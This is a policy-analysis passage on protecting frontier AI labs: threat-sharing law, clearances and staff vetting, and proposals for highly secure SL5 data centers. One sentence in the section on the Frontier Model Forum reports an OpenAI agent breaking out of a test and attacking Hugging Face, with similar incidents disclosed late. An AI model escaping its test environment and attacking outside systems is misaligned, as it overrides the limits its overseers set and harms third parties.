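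The law is now due to expire on December 11, 2026. The House has passed a defense bill that would extend it through 2035, and 35 business associations have urged Congress to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Senate had not begun to debate its own version by early November. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has held up a long renewal because he wants it to address free speech concerns, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

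The lapse of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in 2025 seems to have done less damage than industry had feared. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* reported that the effect on sharing appeared limited. The E-ISAC continued with "business as usual" because it is a private body, according to NERC's *Statement on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*. But the think tank FDD (2026) reported that some companies would not say whether they had continued to share. Companies may have expected Congress to restore the law soon, so a short gap is weak evidence about what would happen if the law ended for good.

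The law also protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", which may not cover everything AI labs want to share. The web addresses in the false conference invitations would clearly count, but a list of accounts that a lab suspects of distillation might not, since those customers may never have broken into anything. Mitch and colleagues suggest that Congress clarify that the law covers AI labs and AI-specific weaknesses. The House's defense bill would add a definition of AI to the law. According to LPPC, which represents large public power utilities, a House committee is also considering the SHARE AI Act, a proposed safe harbor for exchanging information about AI risks.

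### Are antitrust rules a real obstacle?

Competitors that exchange information risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids collusion. The 2015 law exempts the sharing of cybersecurity information. But in June 2026 Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, asked Congress for clearer guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public could obtain information they give the government voluntarily.

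The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) calls these legal obstacles a myth, noting that the antitrust agencies have accepted legitimate sharing about cybersecurity for more than two decades. It argues that companies stay away from government clearinghouses because they don't get timely information they can act on, and cites an automated federal system for exchanging signs of attacks that has long performed poorly.

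The Internet Governance Project is probably right about ordinary break-ins. A lab that sends a rival the address of a malicious server is doing what banks and utilities have done for years. Meserole's request makes more sense for distillation and dangerous abilities in unreleased models. Labs come closer to conduct that antitrust law forbids if they agree to shut out the same customers or tell each other what their next models can do.

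### Private meetings with officials

Companies also need a way to talk to the government as a group. Starting in 2006, they did this through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which let officials and several companies discuss threats in meetings closed to the public. The Department of Homeland Security ended it in 2025.

In the summer of 2026, CISA set up ANCHOR-CI as a successor to CIPAC (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). It has four types of councils and an initial term of two years, which the secretary of homeland security can extend. That February, FDD had warned that companies had received no confirmation that ANCHOR-CI would give them the same legal protection as CIPAC.

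The new arrangement could suit AI labs better in one respect. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said it would allow working groups on particular topics and give a voice to infrastructure operators that had no clear place in CIPAC, according to Cybersecurity Dive. One of these groups could focus on protecting model weights, though CISA has not announced such a group.

### Whether AI counts as critical infrastructure

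The US government recognizes 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, financial services and information technology, but not AI. In August 2026 the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation called for a new sector that would cover AI companies, their models and weights, and the data centers and chips they depend on. According to *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026), the group wanted CISA to lead the sector's cybersecurity because the agency already manages eight others.

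Designation as critical infrastructure affects which companies government agencies help first. It also gives companies access to services that are often free, such as help after an attack, security software and threat intelligence tailored to them. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects the most advanced models to gain this status eventually, either in a new sector or in an existing one such as information technology. But he also expects agencies to fight over who leads, since the Commerce and Treasury departments have also taken prominent roles in AI.

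Designating a new critical infrastructure sector would not make up for CISA's staff losses. Labs would gain most from tailored intelligence, which the government could give them without the designation.

According to the National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), a rule likely to take effect in early 2027 will also require companies in the 16 critical infrastructure sectors to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, with exceptions for many small businesses. A leading lab that counts as an information technology company could have to comply even if AI never becomes a separate sector. These reports could be more useful to other labs than the free services, because they would reveal break-ins that victims might have preferred to keep quiet.

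### The AI-ISAC that has not opened

In July 2025 the White House promised an ISAC for AI in its AI Action Plan. The Department of Homeland Security was to create it with CAISI and the national cyber director. It would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector, and would share warnings about AI with operators of every kind of infrastructure.

In February 2026 Andersen said that a "pre-decisional memo" was still moving through the government and that he knew of no timeline, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Officials were still weighing how much of the AI information-sharing center industry should lead and how to avoid duplicating private groups. The center does not appear to have opened by early December. A private organization at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida has used the name AI-ISAC since October 2025, but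 it is not the center the White House promised.

Some doubt that AI needs its own center. The ISAC for the information technology sector argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* for using existing ISACs. Mitch and colleagues also suggest that the labs could form a special interest group within the IT sector's ISAC, which would probably be quicker than building a new organization. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, calls for something more ambitious, an AI threat fusion center, because low trust and secrecy rules keep the government and the labs from sharing what they know.

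In July 2026 the government launched a different kind of exchange, Gold Eagle, through which AI developers and infrastructure operators share information about software flaws that AI models find and coordinate the repairs, according to the National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. Banks and power companies benefit directly. A lab benefits if someone repairs software it uses, but Gold Eagle is not meant to warn labs about spies. Industry groups say that Gold Eagle also depends on the 2015 law.

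CISA has a voluntary channel that labs could use now. Its January 2025 guidance explains how companies can report AI security incidents and weaknesses to the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with industry. CISA removes the names and shares the findings with other partners. The guidance did not explicitly cover signs of an attack, such as malicious addresses, and Mitch and colleagues suggest adding them.

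The labs' own arrangement has moved faster than the AI-ISAC. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement for its members to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities specific to the most advanced models. All six members have signed it: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meserole told Congress that strengthening such channels would be faster and more effective than building new institutions. He runs one of those channels, but the AI-ISAC's slow progress supports his claim.

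The agreement provides part of what the E-ISAC does for utilities, since one member can warn the others about a new attack without waiting for an official to approve the message. But the forum has no equivalent of CRISP's sensors or of the laboratory that compares their data with classified intelligence, and developers outside the forum are not parties to the agreement. Members also decide for themselves what to share. After an OpenAI agent broke out of a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and other companies disclosed a series of similar incidents, often weeks or months after they happened. The forum's members may have told one another sooner, but outsiders can't check because those exchanges are private.

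## Security clearances and government vetting for private employees

A lab can read classified reports about its attackers only if some of its employees hold security clearances, though a dozen cleared people may be enough. Government background checks could also help a lab keep spies on its own staff away from the model weights, but that would require vetting far more people, since several hundred employees may be able to reach the weights. Many of them are foreign citizens, whom the government normally won't clear.

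### Clearing a few people to hear secrets

An employee who needs a clearance fills in a long questionnaire. According to a former intelligence executive in Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, investigators may then look into the person's finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use and any crimes, and interview employers, neighbors and friends. Officials use the results to decide whether the person may see information classified up to a certain level, usually Secret or Top Secret. Only US citizens qualify for a clearance, though in rare cases the government gives a foreigner limited access to particular classified information without one.

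Under federal rules, a company can get access to classified information only if an agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it and shows that it needs the information for its work. The company then needs a facility clearance, which depends partly on clearances for its top executive and the official in charge of its classified security. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The clearance came from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the Pentagon agency that conducts most background investigations. Anthropic had national security customers, but a lab that only wanted to hear about threats to itself would have no obvious sponsor.

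The government also examines whether a foreign investor or lender could influence the company's decisions in a way that exposes classified information, even if they have never tried to. The company must report foreign stakes of 5% or more, foreign directors, and substantial foreign debts and income. For a small stake, a board resolution that keeps the investor away from classified work may be enough. If foreigners control the company, they may have to hand its management to American citizens whom the government approves.

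Some AI labs have raised money from Gulf state funds, so the ownership review could be slow for them. The review might still be useful in itself, because RAND's SL4 requires a lab to vet its investors, and Mitch and colleagues found no detailed standard for doing so.

Cleared staff may read and discuss the most sensitive intelligence only in a specially built, government-accredited room called a sensitive compartmented information facility. They must leave their phones outside. OpenAI has advertised a job, *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO*, that includes helping to build classified facilities and get them accredited. A lab without such a room has to send its cleared staff to a government office, which causes delays during an attack.

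The Department of Homeland Security has long run a private-sector clearance program that doesn't require the employer to have a classified contract. It covers people who protect critical infrastructure, such as a power company's head of security. A federal official nominates them, and those who pass vetting can attend classified briefings. The program clears only the individual, so the employer still can't store classified documents.

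An AI lab could argue that it qualifies as part of the information technology sector. The Homeland Security program looks like the best fit for a lab that only wants warnings. Its main weakness is that it usually grants Secret clearances, while reports describing a foreign intelligence service's plans are likely to be Top Secret.

### How long a clearance takes

ClearanceJobs reported in 2026 that contractors' employees wait an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a Secret one. In Top Secret cases, the investigation takes 97 days and the decision that follows takes 126, more than half of the total wait.

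These figures look worse than older ones partly because DCSA used to report the average for the fastest 90% of cases and now counts them all. By the older method, a first Top Secret clearance took 206 days in early 2025, against a goal of 114, according to Homeland Security Newswire. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting, still leaves out the slowest tenth. It puts the investigation for the category that includes Top Secret at 60 days, compared with 97 when all cases are counted. If both figures covered the same people, investigations for the slowest tenth would have averaged about 430 days. That estimate is rough because the 97-day figure covers only contractors. A researcher with family and colleagues abroad could well be among the slow cases, because investigators would have more to check.

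DCSA's queue is growing again, from 98,000 pending cases in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the quarter that ended in June. The council blames a surge of requests from the military and other agencies, as well as alerts from continuous vetting, the automated monitoring of criminal, financial and other records that has largely replaced periodic reinvestigations. Cases in which an alert needs follow-up tripled to 27,000 in that quarter. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that agencies had missed their time goals for nearly every phase of the process.

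Agencies reduce the wait by letting people start work after a preliminary decision. About 80% of the workers they vet start this way, according to incomplete data from the council. This may be acceptable for a lab's security staff, who would receive a few briefings before the final decision, but it is riskier for someone who could copy the model weights in their first month.

### Spies on the staff

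In October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, and charged him with trying to intercept conversations, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors allege that he hid a customized recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that searches also found photographs that appeared to show him scouting other rooms. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and pointed out that prosecutors had not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*.

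An employer's ordinary background check would probably have found nothing alarming about Alfozan, who had studied at MIT, worked at Meta and become a permanent US resident, according to World Journal's *OpenAI工程師裝竊聽器 曝美科技公司僱到間諜的風險* ("OpenAI engineer's bug exposes the risk that US tech companies hire spies"). A court filing describes regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. A government investigator might have found that contact, but only if it had begun before the investigation ended.

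Labs already do some vetting of their own. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that Anthropic has hired people from US intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its staff, and that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and put a former FBI official in charge of corporate security. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that it expected more such applications. It also warned that foreign states could pressure employees after they join.

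A check at the time of hiring can't catch an employee whom a foreign service recruits later. Aviv Nahum, who runs a company that sells tools for detecting insider risks, told reporters that the usual approach is to verify a person's identity and then trust whatever the person does. He has a product to sell, but the case of Ahmad Abouammo supports him. A check of citizenship and identity papers would not have exposed Abouammo, an American citizen who worked at Twitter and gave Saudi Arabia private information about critics of its government in exchange for hundreds of thousands of dollars.

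### How other industries screen their workers

The nuclear industry has the most thorough system for vetting employees who never see a classified document. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, anyone who wants to enter the protected parts of a power plant unescorted must pass checks on identity, past jobs, credit and reputation, along with a psychological assessment. The plant also sends the person's fingerprints to the government for an FBI criminal records check. Supervisors must then watch for worrying changes in behavior for as long as the person has access. The plant's operator decides whether to grant access, and foreigners can pass.

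Port workers need a credential from the Transportation Security Administration, which checks their identity, criminal history and possible links to terrorism. The government decides who qualifies, and workers can keep the same card when they change employers. A similar credential could suit AI researchers, who often move between labs, although each new employer would learn only that the person had passed.

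Chemical plants had the narrowest checks. High-risk plants had to have their employees screened against the government's terrorist watchlist until July 2023, when Congress let the program's legal authority expire. The screening identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who had sought access to the plants, according to Mitch and colleagues. They don't say how many people were screened, so the match rate is unknown, and a suspected link doesn't prove a plot. Still, finding ten such people is a substantial result for a check that required little of employees. The same list would do little to protect an AI lab, because a foreign intelligence service would be unlikely to choose a known terrorist to steal model weights.

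The nuclear rules come closest to what a lab needs because they combine official records with the employer's own knowledge and continue to apply after hiring. But the law requires nuclear plants to follow them, and an AI lab that screened its staff as closely would have no comparable law to support it.

### Three ways to vet a lab's staff

Mitch and colleagues describe three forms that government vetting of lab employees could take. In the most demanding, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) would investigate people in sensitive roles as it does contractors and give them clearances, even if their work had nothing to do with a federal contract. These employees would then come under continuous vetting.

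The government could instead run only selected parts of a clearance investigation, such as the search for ties to foreign intelligence agencies, and share the findings with the lab. Nobody would receive a clearance, and the lab would decide whom to hire or restrict. This might work for foreigners, but DCSA would first need new legal authority and procedures.

The lightest option is a name check. A lab would submit the names of people who wanted access to sensitive work, and an agency such as the Department of Homeland Security would check them against security databases. The agency would then tell the lab whether each person passed or failed in each category, such as terrorism, serious crime or links to a foreign intelligence service.

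Suppose a lab has 3,000 employees. Twelve of them, all US citizens, defend it against foreign states and need classified briefings. Another 400 have access to the model weights, 180 of whom are not US citizens.

| | Full clearance | Tailored investigation | Name check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 12 security staff | Can receive secret briefings | Vetted, but can't receive secrets | Vetted lightly, but can't receive secrets |
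| The 220 citizens with access to weights | All eligible | All eligible | All eligible |
| The 180 non-citizens with access to weights | Not eligible | Eligible if the new rules allow it | Eligible |
| Who decides about access to weights | The lab, knowing who has a clearance | The lab, after reading the findings | The lab, after a pass or fail |
| A spy it would probably miss | One recruited after clearance who leaves no trace in official records | One whose warning signs fall outside the selected checks | One whom no agency has yet noticed |

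Full clearances would leave 180 people, or 45% of those who can reach the weights, unexamined. Given a choice, a foreign service would recruit one of them. Suppose one receives monthly payments from a company that a foreign service controls. A name check would pass her unless an agency had already linked her to the service. A tailored investigation might find the payments if it covered her finances, which is a reason not to limit it to searches of intelligence files.

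The sensible arrangement for this lab would be to clear the 12, use tailored investigations for the 400 and run at most name checks on everyone else. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* similarly argues for matching the depth of a check to the harm a person could do. It proposes only an immigration status check and a search of government lists for most staff, with the closest scrutiny reserved for the few who can move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards.

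Before it vets anyone, the lab should also reduce the group of 400 by removing access that people don't need. Former employees told The Indian Express that anybody with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details behind many of its projects. A lab organized like that would have to vet most of its technical staff to protect its training methods. Removing access costs less than investigating people, and it also limits the damage when an investigation misses something.

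### The effect on foreign researchers

The most serious objection to government vetting is that it could drive away the people who make American labs successful. About 70% of leading US-based AI researchers in 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to research that Just Security cites. In April 2026 Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, acknowledged that a considerable share of the company's employees were not US citizens and that some were Chinese. She also estimated that only half of the world's top 300 AI researchers are American, World Journal reports.

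The 70% figure overstates how many people a citizenship rule would exclude, because it includes immigrants who have become citizens and can hold clearances. But Anthropic has already faced a similar rule. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department required it to get a license before giving any foreigner access to two of its models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone outside the company and its own foreign employees from both models. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

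Some technology executives would accept the loss. After Alfozan's arrest, Palmer Luckey of the defense company Anduril and the investor Shaun Maguire called on the industry to focus on hiring Americans. A lab that followed this advice could break the law, since the Immigration and Nationality Act generally forbids employers from preferring citizens to permanent residents unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. Such a rule would also give little protection against an American who needs money, as the Twitter case shows.

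Just Security proposes judging foreign employees by their contacts and conduct rather than their nationality. Existing rules on exports of military technology already let some companies screen foreign employees for regular travel to certain countries, continuing ties with those countries' agents or citizens, and business or financial interests there. This is fairer than a nationality ban, but labs would have to distinguish family life from a risk of espionage. A Chinese researcher who visits her parents every year, for example, has both regular travel and continuing ties. If a lab treated every such contact as disqualifying, it would in effect bring back the ban.

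Vetting can't remove every legal barrier. U.S. law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Citizens of some partner countries are covered by exceptions, but a company generally needs an individual license for each Chinese citizen, and the government's policy is to refuse these licenses for military technical data. A lab may therefore have to exclude a fully vetted Chinese researcher from tests that try to extract weapons information from a model.

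On balance, the workforce objection is strong against requiring clearances for access to weights and much weaker against tailored investigations. Good vetting could protect foreign researchers' jobs, because officials who can check individuals have less reason to exclude whole nationalities. This depends on the checks being quick and trusted. A researcher who waits eight months for approval may take a job at a lab in another country.

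### Employment law, privacy and false alarms

California, where most leading labs have their headquarters, restricts employers' use of background checks. One state law bars questions about criminal history on an initial job application. Another requires employers that buy investigative reports from an outside company to explain the inquiry, get the person's written consent and let them ask for a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because an employer shouldn't give a counterintelligence assessment to the person it concerns.

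Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive findings and send the lab only a recommendation, or that Congress could override the state procedures for a few narrowly defined jobs. Either change would solve the employer's problem, but an employee could lose his job over evidence that he can't see or correct. Letting employees appeal to an official who can read the whole file would reduce that unfairness, and port workers already have a right to appeal.

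Spies are rare, so most of the people a check flags may be innocent. Suppose that two of the invented lab's 3,000 employees are spies, both among the 400 with access to weights, and that a check catches half of all spies and wrongly flags 1% of innocent people. If the lab checks only the 400, it will flag about four innocent employees and one spy on average. If it checks all 3,000, it will flag about 30 innocent employees and still only one spy, which is another argument against running deep checks on everybody. Mitch and colleagues warn that databases can be incomplete or out of date, so the real error rate could be higher. The lab should treat a flag as a reason to look further.

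If the agency reports only a pass or fail, such errors are harder to correct, because the lab doesn't know what the agency found. This can also spoil an investigation. If a lab removes an engineer's access the day after a failed check, a real spy will know he has been noticed. The FBI might have preferred to keep watching whom he met.

Vetting also creates files worth stealing. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background investigation records on 21.5 million people. A hostile intelligence service could use a central list of everyone who can reach a leading lab's weights, with their debts and foreign relatives, to choose whom to approach. Mitch and colleagues call for clear rules on using and storing the data. The safest rule would be to collect less of it, and one advantage of name checks is that they require less data.

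Clearing AI lab employees would add little to DCSA's backlog. If five labs each submitted 400 people for investigation, the 2,000 new cases would lengthen the queue by just over 1%. The employees would still have to wait in that queue unless the government gave them priority over soldiers and contractors.

### Knowing things that colleagues can't

If only a few people at a lab are cleared, they can't tell their colleagues the classified reasons for their decisions. Suppose the head of security learns at a secret briefing that a foreign service controls a company that supplies the lab's data center. She can't tell the engineers why she wants to replace that company's equipment in the middle of a training run, and even hinting at the reason may be a crime. The engineers may reasonably refuse, since the delay is expensive and she offers no evidence.

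A tearline would help if the agency could write one that named the supplier without revealing the source. Otherwise the lab needs at least one cleared executive who can order the work and pay for it without a public explanation, so the 12 cleared people in the invented lab should not all be analysts. It would also help to agree in advance that the head of security may suspend any supplier for a few weeks, so that a single suspension doesn't reveal that she has heard something secret.

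Colleagues still have to take a good deal on trust under this arrangement. Cleared employees may also be wrong, and the people best able to correct them, such as the engineers who know the equipment, can't see the evidence. A lab should therefore prefer an unclassified warning whenever it can get one, and use its cleared staff when the classified details would change what it does.

### What labs have asked for and what they have

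In March 2025 Anthropic asked the White House to speed up clearances for people in the AI industry, so that companies and the government could exchange secret information more easily. The request was meant for people who would receive intelligence, and would not have covered most of the staff with access to model weights. Mulligan's 2026 proposal addressed the workforce more directly. She called foreign employees a "national strategic asset" and wanted companies to help them become citizens as quickly as possible, which would also make them eligible for clearances. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 lets agencies offer willing companies help with vetting personnel, among other services.

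No lab appears to have published how many of its employees hold clearances in 2026. Anthropic's facility clearance implies that at least a few of its senior people do. OpenAI promised in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that cleared engineers would help the government use its models, with cleared safety researchers involved. It has also advertised, in *Personnel Security Specialist*, for someone to process clearances and manage a "high-volume case queue", so its number of cleared employees may be large or growing fast.

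Most of these clearances seem to serve the labs' work for government customers. An engineer needs one to install a model on a military network, even if he has no access to the weights of the next model, while a researcher training that next model may never have needed one. So even an exact count of cleared staff would not show how many of the people who could steal the weights had gone through a government check.

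## The proposal for a national program to reach Security Level 5

Vetting is one part of a larger plan that Nevo published in 2025 through the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. He wants the US government to spend two to three years developing the tools and buildings a lab would need to reach SL5, the level meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. The White House would coordinate the work across the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, and the Commerce and Energy departments.

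Nevo argues that no existing facility can both make full use of a leading model and defend it against such an operation. Locking the weights in a vault would protect them, but nobody could run the model. To run it, a lab has to load the weights onto many chips and connect those chips to users, and each connection is a possible way in. Nevo writes that if American security came to depend on protecting such models tomorrow, the country would still be years from being able to do it.

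### What the government would do

| Area | The government's tasks | Main agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Help labs find flaws in their code, replace insecure parts and prove mathematically that programs behave as intended | NSA, CISA, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency |
| Hardware | Share technology that resists tampering and stops equipment leaking signals, and trace where components come from | DARPA, the National Science Foundation, the Commerce Department |
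| Personnel | Develop screening for staff with sensitive access, and advise labs on limiting that access | CISA, with DCSA and CAISI |
| Facilities | Study, prototype and build highly secure data centers | The Pentagon, the Energy Department, CAISI |
| Joint operations | Attack AI systems as a test, and collect intelligence on threats to them | NSA, US Cyber Command, CIA |

A leading lab's code can run to billions of lines, too many to check by hand. DARPA already has a program to automatically translate software from C, a language prone to memory errors, into the safer language Rust. Nevo would build on that program so that labs could replace weak code without losing its functions.

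The government has withheld some of its anti-tamper technology from industry because it is sensitive. Nevo wants agencies to license or release more of it to chip makers. The Commerce Department would trace components from the factory to the data center, including along the shipping routes where someone could alter them. The government might also stockpile critical parts as it does oil. A rich lab could pay for much of the software research itself, so the case for public help is stronger for hardware.

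Lab employees would also get a clear way to tell the government about threats and suspicious approaches. The few people who could undermine a system's security on their own might eventually need special protection. Nevo thinks each of these measures would be worthwhile even if the White House never set up the whole program.

### From a study to full-scale data centers

The most expensive part of the proposal would have three steps. In the first, CAISI, the Pentagon and the Energy Department would study whether an SL5 data center is feasible, whether they could adapt existing buildings, and what legal powers they would need.

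The Pentagon or the Energy Department would then pay for small prototypes that run finished models but do not train new ones. Engineers would use them to test security technology and train staff, and agencies could use them for sensitive work. In an emergency, a prototype could also hold a model that turned out, after training, to need the highest protection. However, the lab would have trained that model somewhere less secure, and moving the weights can't undo an earlier theft.

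Full-scale construction would follow and would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the data centers, and public-private partnerships would operate them, much as universities and companies run the Energy Department's national laboratories. Only vetted people who needed access for their work could enter. Nevo does not break down the cost or say how many sites the country would need.

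### Quarterly attacks by government teams

Under the plan, the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would lead quarterly test attacks on strategically important AI systems. They would exploit undisclosed software flaws, enter buildings and deceive staff. In some tests they would start with an employee's credentials. Labs would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly.

The schedule looks ambitious compared with CISA's eight-month test, and the exercises would have to be much shorter or overlap. The duty to fix weaknesses would also need a legal basis. If the government owned the data center, it could make fixing them a condition of use.

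### Would the program slow AI development?

Nevo responds to this worry by separating the development of security tools from the decision to use them. A prototype data center or a tested chip design does not restrict any lab until the lab chooses to use it or is required to. Agencies could use the tools to protect models they receive from companies. Labs could also adopt them voluntarily, for a reward, or because the law requires it.

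This works well for research that the government pays for and staffs itself. It works less well for anything that takes up the time of a lab's own security engineers, or that a lab must build into its data centers years in advance. The option is also of little use if no lab is willing to go first. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that the strongest protections in its earlier safety policy might be impossible without collective action, and rewrote the policy around commitments it could keep alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them. So the government may have to do more than develop the tools, because someone would also have to decide when all the leading labs should switch to them.

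### The SL5 Task Force's design

A nonprofit group, the SL5 Task Force, has pursued the same option from the industry's side since March 2025. It began at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, and about 100 specialists from labs, government and data center companies now do its technical work. The group wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so.

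The task force published its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Anthropic's deputy security chief, OpenAI's security chief and Rob Joyce, a former NSA cybersecurity director, contributed to the draft but did not necessarily endorse it.

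Under the proposal, a lab does its sensitive research on a network with no outside connection. Smaller "weight enclaves" inside it hold the weights, and only tested and digitally signed programs can run there. A physical limit on how much data can leave each enclave is meant to keep the weights in even if every other defense fails, so anything large has to leave on encrypted disks. The rooms block radio signals and normally have no windows, and two authorized people must always be present. Researchers keep some freedom outside the enclaves, where AI models can run their own experiments on confined machines without a full human review of the code.

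Training would suffer most because each enclave has to fit in a single facility. Thiergart and colleagues concede that spreading a training run across several sites may become infeasible. One speculative alternative is to carry updates between sites on disks once a day.

The draft relies on companies where it can. A lab's own security chief certifies the building, and the lab vets its staff with a questionnaire modeled on the government's and repeats the check every 13 months for the most sensitive jobs. But Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that private vetting can stop the attackers they describe, and they say labs may need government information or new legal authority. They also have no reliable way to detect malicious content hidden in training data. Current chips lack some of the protections the draft requires, and chip makers need years to add them, so labs must request them before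 the designs are final.

### RAND's data center for finished models

RAND's more recent *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is narrower and closer to Nevo's prototype. It describes an SL5 facility that runs trained models but does not train them. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, uses links that carry data in only one direction, and relies on mathematical proofs for the most critical components. RAND says builders could start today with proven technology, and recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

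The new design is largely consistent with RAND's 2024 judgment that SL5 was not yet possible, because it gives up much of what a lab does every day. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) listed the choices behind a similar facility: fixed software, no networking, very few people on site, and a service that users can reach only intermittently and with delays. An intelligence agency that wants a model to analyze documents overnight could accept these limits, but a company that serves millions of customers could not.

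Training is also harder to protect than running models, because during training labs regularly save the unfinished model so that they can resume after a failure. Each of these checkpoints is a portable copy of the model, and existing security standards do not cover them well, according to FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*.

### What existed by late 2026

By December 2026 this work had produced designs, drafts and mock-ups, but nobody had announced a working SL5 data center. The task force had grown into an organization called Security Level 5, which was prototyping mock data centers with leading labs, according to MATS, a research training program. Anthropic had launched what it calls "moonshot" research projects to find unconventional ways to protect its information.

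In July, the National Institute of Standards and Technology published a more modest document, the draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which compares AI data centers with older supercomputers and makes basic recommendations. The draft follows from the White House's call for standards for high-security AI data centers, but companies do not have to comply, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*. The June 2026 presidential memorandum went further by ordering high-security computing sites.

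Neither the private projects nor the NIST draft came with funding close to the tens of billions of dollars in Nevo's plan, although defense or energy budgets could be paying for related work under other names. On November 30, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) still urged Washington to treat the labs' security as its own responsibility rather than a private business decision.

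### Cost and delay

A program costing tens of billions of dollars would be small compared with the AI industry's spending. The biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), and a $30 billion program would cost less than 5% of that. Taxpayers might still ask why they should protect the property of such rich companies. Nevo answers that the public could bear most of the harm from a theft, but this justifies charging labs rent for the space at least as well as it justifies giving it to them for free.

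Delays could cost more than construction. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life. If the loss grows in proportion to size, a one-gigawatt site would lose more than $5 billion. Shielded rooms, custom chips and inspections of every component could easily add a year.

Daily work would slow down too. In *Security*, a talk at an AI safety conference, Thiergart (2025) said that dividing up information as strictly as secret programs do would ruin productivity. She also didn't think the best engineers would move to the desert to be near a data center. Protecting training methods could require even stricter measures. At their highest security level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list travel restrictions, a ban on remote work and living quarters on site. The experts they consulted mostly agreed that such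 measures were necessary against top states and very costly, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth it.

The task force's partial reply is that it designed SL5 mainly for a lab whose models are close to doing AI research on their own. Thiergart and colleagues expect that at that stage the lab will earn more from using its models for internal research than from customers, so cutting them off from the internet will cost it less. A lab could also keep its ordinary products on ordinary systems and isolate only its most capable model. But the institute that started the task force warned in IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that, without a change of course, AI will probably automate its own research before anyone reaches SL5.

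### Is SL5 attainable?

The supply chain is a good argument for the view, which some experts gave RAND, that nothing could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Companies in Taiwan make most AI chips, and Gladstone AI's report *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project built from existing components could contain Chinese sabotage tools from the start. Gladstone also expects China to delay shipments of generators and transformers if it thinks the United States is close to a breakthrough, TIME reported. Thiergart thinks there is no time to move production to the United States, so other safeguards would have to make up for parts that nobody can fully trust.

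Model weights are unusually easy to defend for something so valuable. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that nobody can memorize them or pass them on in conversation. A physical limit on outgoing data should therefore slow even a thief who has taken over every computer in the building. It would do much less against sabotage or leaks of training methods.

By RAND's definition, an SL5 system could plausibly stop most, but not all, top-priority operations. Thiergart thinks that even an effort that falls short of SL5 would make attacks much more expensive.

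Even if the program succeeded, the benefit might not last long. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) found, using an economic model, that the cost of reproducing an ability tends to fall after a lab shows it is possible. A rival that can't steal a model may build an equal one a year or two later, so SL5 would only delay it. Thiergart replies that a rival who has caught up has more reason to sabotage American models, and that a secure data center also protects against sabotage. SL5 looks attainable for running a few finished models under tight restrictions, but unproven for training new ones.

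### Government control of the buildings

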